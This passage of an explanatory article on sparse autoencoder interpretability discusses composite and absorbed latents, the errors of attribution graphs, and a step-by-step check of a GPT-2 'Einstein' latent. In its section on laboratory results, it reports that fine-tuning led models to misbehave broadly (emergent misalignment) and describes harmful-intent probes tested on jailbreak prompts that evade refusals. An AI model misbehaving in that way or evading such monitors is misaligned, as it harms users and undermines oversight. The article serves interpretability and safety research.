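Composite latents should make it harder to remove one attribute without affecting others. Removing "blue" from the pair dictionary requires removing all three blue latents, which also removes the shape of every blue object. If a shape classifier outputs "no" when nothing is left of an object's representation, each one misclassifies one object in nine. Removing "blue" from the attribute dictionary leaves the shape classifiers' accuracy at 100%.

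On the two datasets tested, the score tended to fall as SAEs became wider, though not at every step. Leask and colleagues present the score as a measure of how well the removal isolates one class, which would mean that wider SAEs do worse. But their formula subtracts the other classifiers' accuracy from the target classifier's accuracy, which would make a lower score better. The formula matches their description only if "accuracy" means the fall in accuracy. Even then, splitting could explain the trend just as well as composition, because 50 latents cover less of a broad concept when each one is narrower.

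Leask and colleagues recommend trying several SAE widths and choosing the one that suits the task. This requires labelled examples of the concept, with some set aside for the final test, because choosing the best of eight SAEs and testing it on the same examples makes it look better than it is. Without labels, a user can at least check whether a finding holds in both a narrow and a wide SAE.

### Tracing computation through latents

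An attribution graph is a map of a computation in which the nodes are active latents and each edge estimates how much one latent affects a later one or the output. For an output y, the estimated effect of a latent is

f (g · d)

where f is the latent's activation, d its decoder direction and g the gradient of y, which gives the change in y for a small change in each entry of the activation vector. If d combines two parts, this single number is the sum of their effects. Suppose blue raises y by 0.5 and square lowers it by 0.5. The "blue square" latent then has an estimated effect of zero and drops out of the graph, even though both of its parts matter.

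*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends treating large attributions as a shortlist to check by ablation or by patching, which replaces part of an activation with its value from another input. This guards against false edges, but it misses a latent whose parts have effects that cancel. The latent's attribution would be too small to make the shortlist, and ablating the whole latent would show no effect either.

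The "short" latent is again the clearest measured case of a hidden part. When Gemma 2 2B spells the word, the latent's effect on the letter S comes from the absorbed "starts with S" direction. A graph would not show that direction. It would show an edge from "short" to S, as if the model had memorised the word's first letter. Chanin and colleagues also warn that absorption can make circuits much larger than expected, because many specific nodes replace one general node.

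These graphs also have errors that don't come from composition. Standard graphs keep the set of active latents at the next layer fixed when one latent changes. Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, tested this on pairs of TopK SAEs on neighbouring layers of small Pythia models. In five public pairs, zeroing one latent changed the active set at the next layer in 74% to 89% of cases. For one pair, the graph's median error was 0.739, on a scale where predicting no change scores 1. Reselecting the active latents from the predicted values cut the error to 0.121.

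Yet this correction made predictions of the model's subject-verb agreement less accurate. The latents that enter and leave the active set imply a larger change than the model makes, so the graph partly tracks changes in the SAE's description of the activation. Composites could make such changes more frequent. For example, if an SAE can use only one latent at a time, either "blue" or "blue square", and blue has strength 1, it switches from "blue square" to "blue" when the strength of square falls from 0.42 to 0.41. The activation vector barely moves, but one latent drops from about 1 to 0 and the other rises from 0 to 1. Li didn't measure whether composites cause more of these switches.

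### Results from AI laboratories

OpenAI has published some of the most detailed reports of a laboratory using SAE latents to examine a model. They concern emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model misbehave much more widely. Using an SAE, OpenAI found a latent for a misaligned persona in GPT-4o. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025) describe the method in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*. The method compares a model before and after the problematic fine-tuning. It first selects the latents whose activations differ most between the two, then tests them on sampled outputs.

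OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* examines latents that are less active in misaligned models than in control models. Steering with the latent whose activation had fallen most brought the misalignment score below 1%, a stronger effect than any other latent had. The latent need not be atomic for this to work, since adding a composite direction can change behaviour just as reliably.

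Composition matters more for explaining the result. OpenAI describes this latent both as "explanatory content" and as an "assistant persona". If its direction combines an explanatory style with a disposition to help, we can't tell from steering with the whole latent which of the two reduced the misalignment. Other latents on the list concern directive, planning, lifestyle and supportive advice. If these share an advice-giving direction, as the "talk" latents share a talking direction, one change in the model could appear on the list as several latents.

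Anthropic also uses SAE latents in this way. The system card for Claude Opus 4.6 lists SAE features among the practical tools Anthropic tried in its alignment assessment.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team got less favourable results. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reported on probes that detect harmful intent in prompts to a chat version of Gemma 2 9B. They trained the probes on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 from other datasets, some with jailbreaks (wordings designed to get round a model's refusals) that were not in the training set. An ordinary linear probe on the activations scored 0.999 on the test prompts, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Probes on one latent couldn't fit even the training set. Probes on about 20 latents could, but did distinctly worse than the linear probe on the test prompts.

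Composition could explain why single latents failed, since no single pair latent identifies blue either. It can't easily explain why a linear probe trained on the SAE's whole reconstruction also did worse on unfamiliar prompts. Performance fell by 0.048, or by 0.039 after the team fine-tuned the SAE on chat data. A dictionary of exact composites would lose nothing in this test, because the nine pair latents reconstruct every coloured shape perfectly. The loss must come from information that the SAE leaves out. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* points to the same problem, since SAEs recovered only 9% of the true features in its synthetic test.

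More atomic latents might not have helped. Smith and colleagues suggest that harmful intent may not be a simple function of a few basic concepts, in which case even a perfect SAE would need many latents to detect it. They also suggest that SAEs may learn the relevant concepts badly or miss some, and that a sparse probe may be able to use latents for misleading correlations just as easily. They suspect a mixture of these causes but didn't separate them.

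Sam Marks, another interpretability researcher, objected that the test is weak evidence about how well SAEs decompose activations. Even with a perfect decomposition, he would not expect probes on a few latents to generalise much better than ordinary probes. One of the DeepMind researchers replied that the team's pessimism also rested on failures on other tasks and on known faults of SAEs, including composition, absorption, missing features and low sensitivity. Nobody has measured how much composition contributes to the case against SAEs. The team decided to give fundamental SAE research a lower priority, at least for a time.

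In the same project, latents also helped reveal a flaw in the data. The team looked for latents that separated harmful prompts from harmless ones and found that one of the best responded to question marks. Only the harmless dataset contained questions, so a probe could have learned to detect punctuation instead of harm. Finding a flaw like this takes only one informative active latent, so composition and absorption interfere little. They interfere most when an inactive latent is taken to mean that a concept is absent, and a monitor that must catch every harmful prompt relies on that inference.

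### Checking a single latent

The Einstein latent in the GPT-2 SAE with 49,152 latents is an example of how a user could check whether a latent is composite before relying on its label. Bussmann and colleagues have published some of the numbers for the first two steps of this check, but the last two need new experiments.

The check starts with a narrower SAE, the one with 3,072 latents. Its two closest latents to the Einstein latent concern science and a mix of economics, maths and physics, each with a cosine similarity of 0.39. Both are well below the threshold of 0.7, so comparing single latents would classify the Einstein latent as new information. Several latents together could still explain much of its direction. The six closest would explain 71% of its squared length if they were perpendicular to each other, but only 36% if every pair had a similarity of 0.2. Finding the actual share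 therefore requires fitting all six jointly. Six well-chosen random directions would explain about 7%, so either 36% or 71% would indicate shared structure.

Next, the user decomposes the direction with a meta-SAE and repeats this with several random seeds for the meta-SAE and, if possible, the original SAE. Parts that appear in only one run are poor candidates. Suppose "German" and "science" recur, along with a remainder they don't explain.

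The third step is to look for missed cases. The user collects sentences about Germans, half of them about Einstein, and measures how often the dictionary's general "German" latent is active in each half. If the German latent is active on 90% of the other sentences but only 10% of those about Einstein, the Einstein latent has probably absorbed it. The user also tries sentences that refer to Einstein indirectly, such as "the physicist who proposed general relativity", to see where the Einstein latent itself is inactive.

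Finally, on prompts about Einstein's country or profession, the user separately subtracts the "German" part of the latent's contribution, the "science" part, and the remainder, and records how the log-probabilities change each time. As a baseline, they also subtract random vectors of the same length.

| Result | Likely meaning |
|---|---|
| "German" affects only the country and "science" only the profession | The model uses the two parts separately |
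| Each part affects both answers | The parts are probably not separate units for this task |
| The remainder affects answers about Einstein that the parts don't | The model also has a direction specific to Einstein |
| No part has more effect than a random direction | The decomposition may describe the SAE more than the model |

If the first and third results hold, the latent's label should list "German" and "science" as well as Einstein. Someone who wants to change only Einstein's nationality in the model should then edit the "German" part. If the last result holds, the meta-latents offer no finer control on these prompts, and the user should test the whole latent instead.
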